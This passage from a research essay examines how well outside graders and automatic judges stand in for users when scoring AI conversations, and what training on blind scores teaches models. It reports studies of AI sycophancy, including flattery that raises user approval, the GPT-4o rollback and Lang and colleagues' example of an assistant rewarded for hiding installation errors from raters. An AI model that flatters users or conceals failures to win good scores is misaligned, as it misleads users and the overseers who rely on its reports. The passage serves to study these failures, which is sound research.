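
These differences don't show up in the averages. Users gave the emotional conversations a mean preference of 3.47, and outsiders gave the ones they read a mean of 3.50. A developer who compared only these means would conclude that outsiders were excellent substitutes for users, even though outsiders could barely tell which conversations a given user had liked.

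The outsiders also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommended 0.8 as a standard and 0.667 as the lowest value for even tentative conclusions. In DUO it was below 0.25 for every question. For preference in the emotional conversations it was 0.20, which means that the outsiders disagreed 80 per cent as much as they would have by chance. For empathy it was −0.09, so there was no shared outsiders' view of empathy for the users to agree or disagree with.

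Ratings this noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, so the gap between users and outsiders could be mostly noise. By a standard correction, with an alpha of 0.20, the average of three outsiders could correlate at roughly 0.65 at most with a perfectly reliable rating from the user, so noise among the outsiders doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.14. In the informational conversations, where alpha for preference was 0.11, the maximum is about 0.5. The observed 0.35 isn't far below that, so more raters per conversation might have brought the outsiders' ratings noticeably closer to the users'.

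The samples are small, with 50 emotional and 46 informational conversations. Of the three correlations, only 0.35 is statistically distinguishable from zero. The approximate 95 per cent interval is −0.15 to 0.4 for the emotional conversations and 0.05 to 0.6 for the informational ones, so the data can't establish that outsiders judge one kind better than the other. However, the interval for the emotional conversations makes a close match between outsiders' and users' judgments unlikely.

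Reading the full dialogue did not close the gap. The users had no earlier relationship with the model, and the outsiders read everything that had passed between them, so missing history does not explain the gap here. The outsiders still lacked access to the user's own tastes and feelings. In one case, the user began by saying they had been ready to do their taxes at the weekend. The model twice wrongly guessed that something had gone wrong or that they were late, and the user corrected it each time. The user gave the model a 2 for how similar its style was to their own, while the outsiders gave it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders noticed how similar the two styles had become by the end, whereas the user remembered having to adapt.

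Automatic graders may judge more like outsiders than like users. When Numaya and colleagues had GPT-4o score the similarity of style, its scores generally followed the outsiders' ratings more closely than the users'. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to infer from the text whether the user minded being corrected about their taxes.

### When the user is charmed

So far, the user's own rating has been the standard, and outsiders have fallen short of it. But a user may rate a flattering assistant highly because of the flattery, and an outsider may see this more clearly than the user does.

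In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people respond to such flattery through two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model, which tended to take their side, or a model that did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterward more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

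Nobody heard from the other person in these conflicts, so the experiment can't show which participants were at fault. But the researchers assigned participants to the models at random, so the two groups should have been equally at fault on average, and the difference in their confidence must come from the models' replies. The replies had this effect even though the participants knew their relationships far better than any grader could.

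In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report a similar preference in political conversations. Across three experiments, their 3,285 participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Participants also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users can't tell that a chatbot is slanting its answers in their favour, asking them to rate its fairness will not reveal the slant.

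Users don't always respond well to flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to match the user's. People trusted a neutral chatbot more when it came round to their opinion, but they found a complimentary one less authentic and trusted it less when it did the same. Perhaps the combination was too obvious. The result is only modestly reassuring, because it suggests that users penalise clumsy sycophancy and reward the subtler kind.

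Given the evidence of charm, a low correlation with the user's preference in DUO doesn't always mean the outsiders judged badly. If an outsider gives 2 to a conversation that the user gave 5, the outsider may have missed a shared joke, or the user may have enjoyed being praised for a bad idea. DUO can't distinguish these cases because it has no independent measure of whether the conversation helped the user.

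### Strangers' verdicts as a baseline

One way to detect sycophancy is to compare a model with people who have no reason to please the user. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for social sycophancy, its term for excessively preserving the user's "face", or desired self-image. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, but social sycophancy can occur without one, for instance when a model comforts someone who has behaved badly and never mentions the behaviour.

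*ELEPHANT* tests models partly on posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. It takes posts where the voters blamed the writer and checks whether models do too. Across these posts and more general requests for advice, the models protected the user's desired self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did.

Strangers on Reddit have the same limitation as a grader who sees only a transcript, since they read one post about people they have never met. Suppose a man writes that he refused to lend his sister his car on the morning of her job interview, and the forum condemns him. He may have left out that she crashed it in May and again in June. Someone who knew them both might take his side, but a model that did so would count as sycophantic by the forum's standard.

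But posters usually have a motive to tell the story in their own favour, and they can include any excuse they like. When strangers condemn a man based on his own account, the facts he left out are at least as likely to make him look worse as better. This makes a guilty verdict from the forum better evidence than an acquittal. A guilty verdict is weaker evidence when posters habitually blame themselves, because they may omit the facts that would excuse them.

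The forum baseline is less convincing as a standard for how to deliver criticism than for who is at fault. An anonymous commenter will never meet the poster and loses nothing by being rude, so the forum's usual tone isn't a neutral standard of candor. A model that tells the man "I can see why you were worried about the car, but she needed it that morning and you let her down" has softened the criticism without withholding it, as a friend might. Counting that softening as sycophancy would treat the way strangers talk online as the norm for every relationship.

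*ELEPHANT* includes another test that depends less on the forum being right. It presents each conflict to a model from both sides in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. The forum has a separate verdict for quarrels in which neither party is to blame, so clearing the poster normally implies that the other person was at fault. A model that clears both the car's owner and his sister has therefore contradicted itself. An outsider can detect the contradiction without knowing anything about the family, but neither sibling would notice it from their own conversation.

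### Who should answer which question?

The participant and the outsider can each answer some questions better than the other, but neither is a sufficient standard alone. The participant can say what a phrase meant, what the two of them had agreed, and whether a remark hurt. In the resignation example, the user can explain "the grenade" at once. Users may misremember what they asked for, so a stored record is better evidence of that where one exists, but it won't show how a remark felt.

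Outsiders are better placed to check whether a reply is true, whether it contradicts itself, and whether it would have favoured the other party if that party had asked. DUO offers slight evidence for asking outsiders about the text. In the informational conversations, their ratings of the model's consistency correlated at 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, while their direct guesses at the user's preference correlated at 0.35. With 46 conversations, the difference could be due to chance, and the consistency ratings predicted little in the emotional conversations.

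Judging whether a reply is both tactful and candid takes an outsider as well as the person who received it. For example, if a pupil asks an assistant for blunt feedback on a story, an outsider can check the story's faults but may penalise the bluntness the pupil asked for. The pupil can say whether the reply was humiliating, but if the pupil alone gives the score, an assistant that says the story is ready to submit may score higher than one that names the faults.

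When an assistant's help leaves someone else worse off, the user's satisfaction is a particularly poor guide to whether the assistant showed appropriate partiality or loyalty. The piano seller will be pleased with advice that gets a higher price, whichever side the assistant was supposed to be on. The buyer, like the sister who needed the car, isn't part of the conversation and doesn't rate it. An outsider who knows the assistant's role can take the interests of these absent people into account.

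## What does training on such scores teach a model?

A grader's mistake about one reply does little harm, but training repeats it over thousands of replies, so the grader's lack of context can change how the model treats all its users.

This example returns to the person who asks whether a short story is ready to submit, with new invented numbers. Sixty per cent of the people who send this message are new users, and 40 per cent are pupils who have had months of coaching and have asked for bluntness. The assistant can write a blunt reply, a gentle one, or a middling one that names the faults but softens them somewhat. The two middle columns show the scores out of ten that a grader would give if they knew which kind of user had asked.

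| Reply | New user (60%) | Coached user (40%) | Context-blind average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Gentle | 8 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Middling | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

A grader who can't tell the two groups apart gives each reply its average score across both, so the middling reply scores highest even though it isn't the best for either group.

### Why the model stops tailoring its replies

Suppose the assistant uses its memory correctly to give new users the gentle reply and pupils the blunt one. These replies are worth an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4 to the people who receive them. But the blind grader gives the gentle reply 6.0 and the blunt reply 4.8 whoever receives them, so they average only 0.6 × 6.0 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 5.52. Sending everyone the middling reply would average 6.4.

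Reinforcement learning acts on this difference by comparing small groups of replies to the same request from a pupil. A typical algorithm makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. With one reply of each kind, the average is about 5.7, so the blunt reply that the pupil asked for becomes less likely. As blunt replies become rarer, the average rises above 6.0, and gentle replies start to become less likely too. Since the scores are the same for every user, training gradually removes the memory's influence on the reply.

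The missing context is worth 2.0 points, the difference between 8.4 and 6.4. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives the general form of this comparison for a choice between two replies. The expected reward from choosing separately for each known user is at least as high as the expected reward from the best single choice for everyone, and the two are equal only if the same reply is best for all users.

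The middling reply wins here because the groups are of similar size. If new users made up 80 per cent, the gentle reply would average 7.0 and the middling one 6.2. Training would then favour the gentle reply, which suits new users best, but pupils would get a reply worth 3 to them instead of 9. The average loss would fall to 1.2 points, but pupils would bear all of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in a hypothetical chatbot for college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their ratings to mention the grants less often, which helps the majority a little but badly hurts the students who need the money.

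A reward model trained on comparisons would favour the gentle reply even with the original 60–40 split, because that reply beats each alternative 60 per cent of the time and comparisons don't record by how much. Everyone would then get a reply with an average value of 6.0, and the loss would grow to 2.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) therefore adds the time each rater took to choose, which can indicate how strong the preference was.

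A reward model can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They mixed comparisons that raters had made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. In one version of the method, the text explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, against 89 and 77 per cent when they used each set separately. Such a model might estimate that the blunt reply is worth either 2 or 9, but not which score applies to which user. If a developer cautiously trained a model to choose the reply with the highest minimum score, the middling reply would win more clearly than before, since its lowest score is 6 and the others' are 3 and 2.

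### Who sees the context?

The harm from blind grading depends on what context the model has. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) distinguishes models that can adapt to each person's features from models that have to give everyone the same reply. It also matters whether the grader has the context, which gives three cases.

When the model and the grader both have the relational context, the grader gives the gentle reply an 8 if it goes to a new user and the blunt reply a 9 if it goes to a pupil. Tailoring replies to the user then gets the full average score of 8.4, so training encourages it, provided that the grader uses the context properly.

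When the model sees the relational context but the grader doesn't, training pushes the model away from tailoring its responses to that context. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of raters who see only part of what the model sees. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no errors may assume that the installation worked, so training rewards the assistant for hiding them. The paper also proves a result for situations in which the same events always look the same to the rater. If training on such ratings leads to anything less than the best conduct, the model makes its results look better than they are, gives up real value to make a good impression, or both.

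Most of the damage in the story example is "overjustification", which means sacrificing value for appearance. The blind grader undervalues the tailored replies by 2.88 points on average. Switching to the middling reply cuts that underestimate to 0.24, but the middling reply is worth 2.0 points less to users.

A grader could try to make up for the missing context by assuming that a blunt reply meant the user had asked for bluntness. It would then give blunt replies 9 and gentle ones 8, and tailoring replies to each user would again score 8.4. But the model could score 9 every time by being blunt to everyone, which is worth only 4.8 to the users. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and real value would match if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves, which they call unrealistic. Training makes it harder still because it keeps changing the model's behaviour.

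An assistant without memory or instructions can't tell which group a user belongs to, so it has to choose one reply for both. A grader that also lacks this context correctly ranks the middling reply first, so blind grading by itself does no harm. Users still get 2.0 points less than they would from tailored replies, but an informed grader couldn't recover those points. Its scores would average out to the same 4.8, 6.0 and 6.4 because the assistant would still be giving both groups the same reply.

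The model could, however, ask "Do you want this straight or gently?" If the user answers and the next reply fits, the exchange is worth 8.4 minus the points lost to the extra turn, so asking is better if that loss is below 2.0 points. A grader who reads only the first exchange sees a question instead of feedback. Under a rubric that gives credit for identifying the faults and answering clearly, the question would score close to zero.

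Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models often guess at what an ambiguous request means because raters compare only the next reply, and may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question that leaves the work undone. This explanation is speculation. Their experiments used short factual questions and showed that models answer better if the training labels take account of what happens later in the conversation.

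A grader can also reward a question immediately if its rubric lists what the user left out. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the model loses 2.0 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that covers nothing on the list, but gains 0.8 if the question covers at least one item and 1.0 if it covers them all. For the short story, somebody would have to list how blunt the user wants the criticism to be. Rewarding every question would also be a mistake. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which penalizes models for each extra turn, reports that one model had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative overall score because it took too many turns. The pupil already answered the question months ago, and so has more reason than most users to find it annoying.

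### When a change of context reverses the verdict

If the grader receives the context, it may still misuse it. The error bound that Pitis and colleagues published in 2024 covers a grader that weighs several possible contexts as well as one that makes a single guess. Let Δ_c be how much better one reply is than another in context c, and let p(c | x) be the probability of that context given the message x. With hats for the grader's own estimates, its error about the overall difference between the replies is at most

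Σ p(c | x) · |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + Σ |Δ̂_c| · |p(c | x) − p̂(c | x)|.

The first sum is the error in judging the replies once the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. In the story example, the gentle reply is 6 points better than the blunt one for new users and 6 points worse for pupils, so it is 1.2 points better on average. A grader who thinks that 90 per cent of users are new will estimate the difference at 4.8, an error of 3.6 that comes entirely from inference. A grader who has the right proportions but thinks the blunt reply is only 2 points better for pupils will estimate it at 2.8, an error of 1.6 that comes entirely from judgment. Giving graders the context removes only the error in inference.

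Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to measure the error in judgment, using examples in which the context alone determines the better reply. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. The first is better for a pupil in a nutrition class, and the second is better for someone entering a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 paired examples. People checked 100 judgments in each of two versions of the dataset and agreed with at least 95 per cent of them.

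Without context, the graders chose the intended reply about half the time, as the design ensures. Eight models not specially trained on this data were right 68 to 93 per cent of the time when they saw a short criterion such as "considers the economic impact". Their accuracy fell to 63 to 81 per cent when they saw a description of the user's situation and had to work out what it implied. A model that Pitis and colleagues trained on similar examples reached 96 per cent with the descriptions.

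Other tests showed that a grader could easily keep applying its usual preferences despite instructions to do otherwise. Pitis and colleagues told the models to rate bad replies higher, which should have reversed nearly all their verdicts. On a set of real chatbot comparisons, six of the eight untrained models still agreed with the original human preference more than half the time.

These models date from 2024, and the data were synthetic, mostly in English and limited to single exchanges. The contexts also describe what the user needs the text for, which is easier to state than what six months of coaching have established. *MiCRo* (2025) later used this dataset and others to train a reward model with several scoring functions and a component that chooses among them based on context. *RMGAP* (2026) argues that how well reward models adapt to different preferences remains largely unexplored,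 and provides 1,097 new test cases to measure it.

The most worrying later result is that graders given a user's past choices may not learn the user's taste. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on those choices, so that replies the user had preferred appeared as rejected. Graders that had learned the user's taste should have reversed many of their verdicts, but on average only 14 per cent of their correct verdicts changed. The graders did use the history. On one dataset, it raised one model's accuracy on its training examples from 48 to 97 per cent. That model's accuracy on new comparisons was only 53 per cent, so it had probably learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions the user had asked before.

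Wang and colleagues' own method turns the past choices into small adjustments to the grader's weights, and it raised the share of changed verdicts to 78 per cent. They tested only small models, with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, on simulated users. Larger graders may do better, but a developer can't assume that a grader uses the history just because it is in the prompt.

Partial attention to context can also help some users and not others. Suppose the grader's score is 30 per cent informed score and 70 per cent blind average. For new users, the gentle reply gets 6.6 and the middling one about 6.3, so training now teaches the model to be gentle with them. For pupils, the middling reply still gets about 6.6 and the blunt one about 6.1. The informed score would need a weight of more than 44 per cent for training to teach the model to be blunt with pupils, as they asked.

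A grader could also err by rewarding every use of a remembered preference. The pupil who wanted blunt criticism of short stories may not want it for a eulogy. *PairPref* (2026) tests assistants on pairs of situations, one where a preference applies and one where the assistant should set it aside. A model that always applies the preference gets no credit for telling the two situations apart.

### The GPT-4o rollback

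In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

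Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model based on the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode shows that a model can score well on immediate approval while getting worse at serving its users. Someone who gives a thumbs-up when the model encourages them to quit their job doesn't yet know how quitting will turn out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promises to correct the focus on short-term feedback by giving long-term satisfaction more weight.

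The episode is weaker evidence about relational context. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, who knew their own history with the assistant, so an outsider's ignorance of that history can't explain why they approved of flattery. OpenAI doesn't say who or what produced the primary reward signal. If it came largely from outside graders, the episode counts in their favour, since their scores were restraining the model. OpenAI's account also doesn't show how much the users' ratings contributed, because several changes arrived together and it gives no results for the update without those ratings.

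The rollback also did not solve the problem of having a single default. OpenAI acknowledged that no default could suit every preference among 500 million weekly users, and said it would give them more control over the model's personality. But giving the model more context does not always help. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. An assistant that remembers how much a writer wants to be published can flatter them more effectively, and the writer may respond with a thumbs-up.

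## Do a grader's scores improve when it is told about the relationship?

Telling a grader about the relationship can change its scores without making them more accurate. If a grader raises a blunt reply's score from 5 to 8 after learning that the pupil asked for bluntness, the new score is better only if the reply deserved something closer to 8 than to 5. To check, researchers need to compare the scores with verdicts they have good reason to trust, and only some of the relevant studies had such verdicts.

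### What to supply, and what it costs

In the example of the writing pupil, the developer could give the grader any of the following.

| Information | Example | Who could supply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | Six months of coaching sessions | The developer, from stored conversations | Length, and exposure of everything the pupil wrote |
| A summary of the history | "Has revised four stories and takes criticism well" | The assistant's memory, another model or a person | Omissions and mistakes in the summary |
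| The assigned role | "You are a writing coach" | The business that built the product | Small, unless its instructions are confidential |
| Agreements | "Asked in March for unsoftened criticism" | The user, or the developer from stored conversations | Finding them and checking that they still hold |
| The user's circumstances | Age, job, health, income | The user | Disclosure of sensitive facts |

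The complete conversations contain the most information, but they are long. At two 2,000-word sessions a week, six months of coaching comes to about 104,000 words. A human rater who reads 250 words a minute would need seven hours before scoring a single reply. A model reads much faster, but in the rubric training that Gunjal and colleagues describe, it scores 16 replies to every question. To score the replies to one message from the pupil, it would have to process about 1.7 million words, unless the software can reuse its work on the shared history.

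The history also contains details unrelated to the reply. The pupil may have mentioned a divorce to explain a missed deadline, and the former spouse never agreed to let a rater read about it. Passing on only the line about unsoftened criticism exposes much less, but a person or a program still has to search the whole history to find it. If the grader is a model, no person has to read the history to score the reply, though the developer may still want people to check some of the scores.

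Privacy also limits what researchers can study. Kempermann and colleagues asked people what they would tell a chatbot because examining real prompts raised ethical and logistical problems. They suggest that users could donate their conversations, but donated conversations cover only some kinds of users. They also point to Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms. It could apply to a service like ChatGPT if regulators classified it as one. Most researchers avoid the problem by inventing users, which takes labour and may produce people unlike the real ones.

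### The same advice for different people

Kempermann and colleagues studied advice on health and personal finance, with four themes in each area, such as debt management and home ownership. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept six questions per theme. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered these questions without knowing anything about the user.

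People with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advising then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile had 14 items, including income and debts. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme.

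The grader, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7 based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. It rated each reply for a generic user, and again for a user with a particular profile.

The typical score fell from 5 ("safe") without a profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For medium-vulnerability users, it fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For low-vulnerability users, it stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for all three models that gave the advice.

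For example, advice to put all spare cash toward the highest-interest credit card may suit someone with a steady salary but could leave someone else without money for insulin.

The replies were identical in both conditions, so the drop from 5 to 3 must come from what the grader knew. The drop doesn't show that the models should have given different advice, because they didn't know who was asking. If the three levels of vulnerability were equally common, the informed scores for health advice would average a little over 4, so a blind score of 5 would be too high even as an average. How common each level is among real users is unknown, and the profiles weren't a representative sample.

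In a second study, the researchers put one, three or five facts about the user into the question, so the advising model saw them too. They added the facts in one of two orders, based on separate rankings of 14 items. Ten professionals per theme ranked the items by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. For highly vulnerable users, the informed score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the blind score.

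The order made no significant difference. On average, the two rankings shared 4.5 of their top five items for health and 3.75 for finance, so people say they would disclose much the same facts that professionals want to know. They may not actually type what they say they would, and the experiment included at most five facts.

Nobody compared o3's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, so the study has no measure of their accuracy. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation. They regard the consistent pattern across models and topics as preliminary evidence that the grader is reliable, but the same grader produced all the scores, and one that marked down any advice to a person with debts and an illness would be just as consistent. The study therefore shows that user information can change a safety score a great deal, but it only makes it plausible that the lower score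 is right.

The evidence also applies to relationships only by analogy. The profiles describe a person's circumstances but not that person's history with the assistant. A grader could know all 14 items about the pupil and still not know about the request for bluntness.

### When context changes the winner

Malaviya and colleagues supplied context as follow-up questions and answers. If a user asks whether coffee is good for you, for example, the assistant might ask whether they have hypertension. Language models wrote the questions and several possible answers to each, and a model then chose one answer per question so that the answers were consistent with each other. The average query had about nine questions. People who checked a sample of 154 queries judged about 76 per cent of the questions important and about 90 per cent of the sets of answers realistic.

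The researchers used this context to compare three pairs of models. They first held the replies fixed and gave the context only to the graders. When the graders were language models, the winner changed in all three pairs. GPT-4o, for example, lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash by 39 to 53 per cent without the context and won by 54 to 46 with it. Human graders picked the same winners with and without the context. When the models that wrote the replies also received the context, human graders picked a different winner in two of the three pairs, but the replies they were grading had changed too.

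These results can't show whether the model graders improved or overreacted, because there was no correct winner to compare their choices with. The researchers measured agreement instead. With the replies held fixed, context raised agreement among model graders by 8 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Graders can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Nine questions and answers can serve as a checklist, and two graders who count how many items a reply satisfies will tend to agree even if the user cares about only one of them. Malaviya and colleagues suspect that the model graders relied on such checks. The human graders had to go through the list before giving an overall preference, so the procedure, and not just the information, may have affected their verdicts. A better sign of improvement is that graders'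 written reasons mentioned surface features such as style and length less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points, and content more often.

Context also showed what sort of user the models' ordinary replies seemed to be written for. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's ordinary replies would suit different people. By its ratings, the replies suited users with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, and seemed to suit Western, middle-to-high-income, and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings of 25 queries per characteristic correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the income finding is the least secure. Nobody tested which relationship with the user the ordinary replies were suited to.

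### Explaining a word and changing the standard

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found mixed evidence on whether graders use what they are told. The study asked 13 models to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe, and measured their accuracy against labels from professional annotators. Some requests were hard to understand without an explanation. For example, a request might contain recent slang that the context defined.

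One dataset had 194 English prompts with words or events from after July 2024, which many of the models had probably not seen in training. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many unsafe prompts a grader catches with how many of its warnings are correct. The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, but the gain varied by grader, and one model did slightly worse with them. A second dataset had 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, on which the explanations gave no consistent benefit. Most of the models probably knew the regional terms already. Explanations that belonged to other prompts did not noticeably hurt performance on either dataset.

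Graders adapted much less when given a new standard. Alloula and colleagues rewrote the definition of safety so that, for example, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On the multilingual data, the new definitions should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5 per cent. Leaving out the original definition made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests they had been applying a definition learned in training.

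When the researchers kept the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the graders followed the changed rules more than twice as well. Evidently they could apply the changed rules, but the word "safe" led them to apply their usual standard instead.

Relational context can explain what a word means or change the standard a grader should apply. In the resignation example, a grader needs to know that "the grenade" is a letter. This is like being told the meaning of new slang, and graders will probably use it. The pupil's request for unsoftened criticism is different because it requires the grader to stop deducting points for harshness. If graders' usual standard for good feedback is as hard to override as their usual standard for safety, they may deduct the points even after reading about the request. When Pitis and colleagues told graders to prefer worse replies, the graders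 often still applied their usual standard.

A developer could try the same method with the labels by asking whether the criticism is "as direct as the user requested" instead of whether it is "good feedback", but nobody has tested this for tone.

### Telling the grader what the user said before

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the pupil's case. It contains 403 invented conversation histories, each with about 27 turns over two or three sessions. In one, a user who had accepted only online options later says they would prefer a mix of online and in-person. Each history comes with one reply that uses it properly and another with one planted error. The faulty reply may ignore a preference that still applies, follow one that doesn't, or give a preference the wrong weight. The grader reads one reply at a time and decides whether it uses the history correctly,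 too little or too much.

Accuracy is measured against the planted errors. People checked a sample of 100 histories and found the intended error in 88 of the faulty replies, and the researchers rewrote the other 12. Other annotators independently judged how much influence each piece of information should have, and they agreed with the researchers in 86 per cent of cases.

In 50 of the histories, the researchers deleted the turns in which the user expressed the relevant preference. The share of correct replies that graders wrongly marked as faulty rose by 55 percentage points. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns changed that share by only 2 points. This is good evidence that a grader without the relevant part of the history will penalise an assistant for using it. The effect may be smaller for a grader that is told part of the history is missing, since it would have less reason to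 treat the preference as made up.

Giving the grader only the few relevant turns could save money and protect privacy, but it led graders to reject more correct replies. When they saw only those turns and the final request, they wrongly rejected 24 per cent of correct replies on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when they saw the full conversation with the same turns highlighted. They caught about as many errors either way. Perhaps the short version left them unsure whether the user had said something else that mattered. For the pupil, this suggests that the single line from March is a poorer substitute for the full six months than it seems, even if that line is the only relevant one.

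The full history did not make the graders reliable, either. Two human annotators caught 94 per cent of the replies that ignored an applicable preference, while the best of the four models with published results caught 64 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, the graders labelled 27 per cent of these replies as relying too much on the history, which is the opposite error. For replies that did overuse the history, the best model caught 70 per cent and the annotators 56 per cent, but the model also rejected far more correct replies than the annotators did.

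Graders did much better at comparing replies than at scoring them separately. When they saw the correct and the faulty reply side by side, they picked the correct one 89 per cent of the time. When they scored the two separately, the correct one got the higher score in only 63 per cent of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. A developer who can supply the history may therefore get more from it by asking graders to compare replies instead of scoring each one.

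All these histories are synthetic, in English, and about practical tasks. They test whether a grader can follow what a user wants, which is part of the pupil's case, but not whether it can tell if months of coaching have made harshness acceptable.

### What models expect of friends, relatives and strangers

A grader told that two people are sisters still needs knowledge of what sisters expect of each other. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 450 everyday breaches of social norms. In the study, 871 people and six language models answered questions about how family and close friends, looser acquaintances, and strangers would react to the breaches, and how they ought to react.

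People expected strangers to do nothing in 60 per cent of cases, and family or close friends in 22 per cent. They expected a verbal or physical confrontation from close relations in 35 per cent of cases and from strangers in 8 per cent. The models predicted more punishment than people did, and their predictions of who would act were least accurate for strangers. The models also rarely predicted that a wrongdoer's family and close friends would feel ashamed or guilty. These two feelings made up about 19 per cent of the emotions people attributed to close relations, and between 4 and 11 per cent of those the models attributed to them.

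The standard here is what people expect, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Rai and colleagues point out that people may also overestimate how harshly others react. The results still suggest how a grader could go wrong, although this is an inference because the experiment didn't include any grading. Suppose a user has had a loud party and an assistant says, "The people across the street probably won't mention it." A grader that predicts a confrontation might mark this as false reassurance, when most people would find it realistic.

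Models may also predict that a relationship affects what people do but leave it out of their own verdicts. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models predicted much less reporting when the witness and the culprit were close. But when asked whether reporting the crime was right, the models nearly always answered yes, whoever the culprit was. Their answers about what they would do themselves stayed close to their answers about what is right.

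Such a model may be right, since a sister may have as much duty to report a serious assault as a stranger. But as a grader it might read that the user and the culprit are siblings, correctly predict that the user will hesitate, and still give the same score to advice that ignores the hesitation.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared such shifts in models with those in people. They gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a rule to help somebody, and changed the person in need from a stranger to someone close, such as a family member. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, this change raised support for breaking the rule by 12 percentage points, while spelling out the good consequences raised it by 8. Most models, by contrast, responded more strongly to the consequences than to the relationship.

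When the relationship changed, the models also tended to shift on different dilemmas from people. For six models, the correlation between their shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.43. These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, and the survey records what people choose, which may not be what is right. Still, they suggest that a model whose answers depend on the relationship may not respond to it as people would.

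### When the relationship is with the assistant

These experiments vary the relationships between people. No published experiment appears to have given graders the same reply with different accounts of the relationship between user and assistant and checked whether the scores became more accurate.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested how an assistant's answers to factual questions changed when the user added remarks about their relationship. The remarks presented the user as close to the assistant, as its superior or as its subordinate. One of the remarks for closeness was "There's an ease between us that I appreciate." The paper did not study whether a grader's verdict should change with these remarks.

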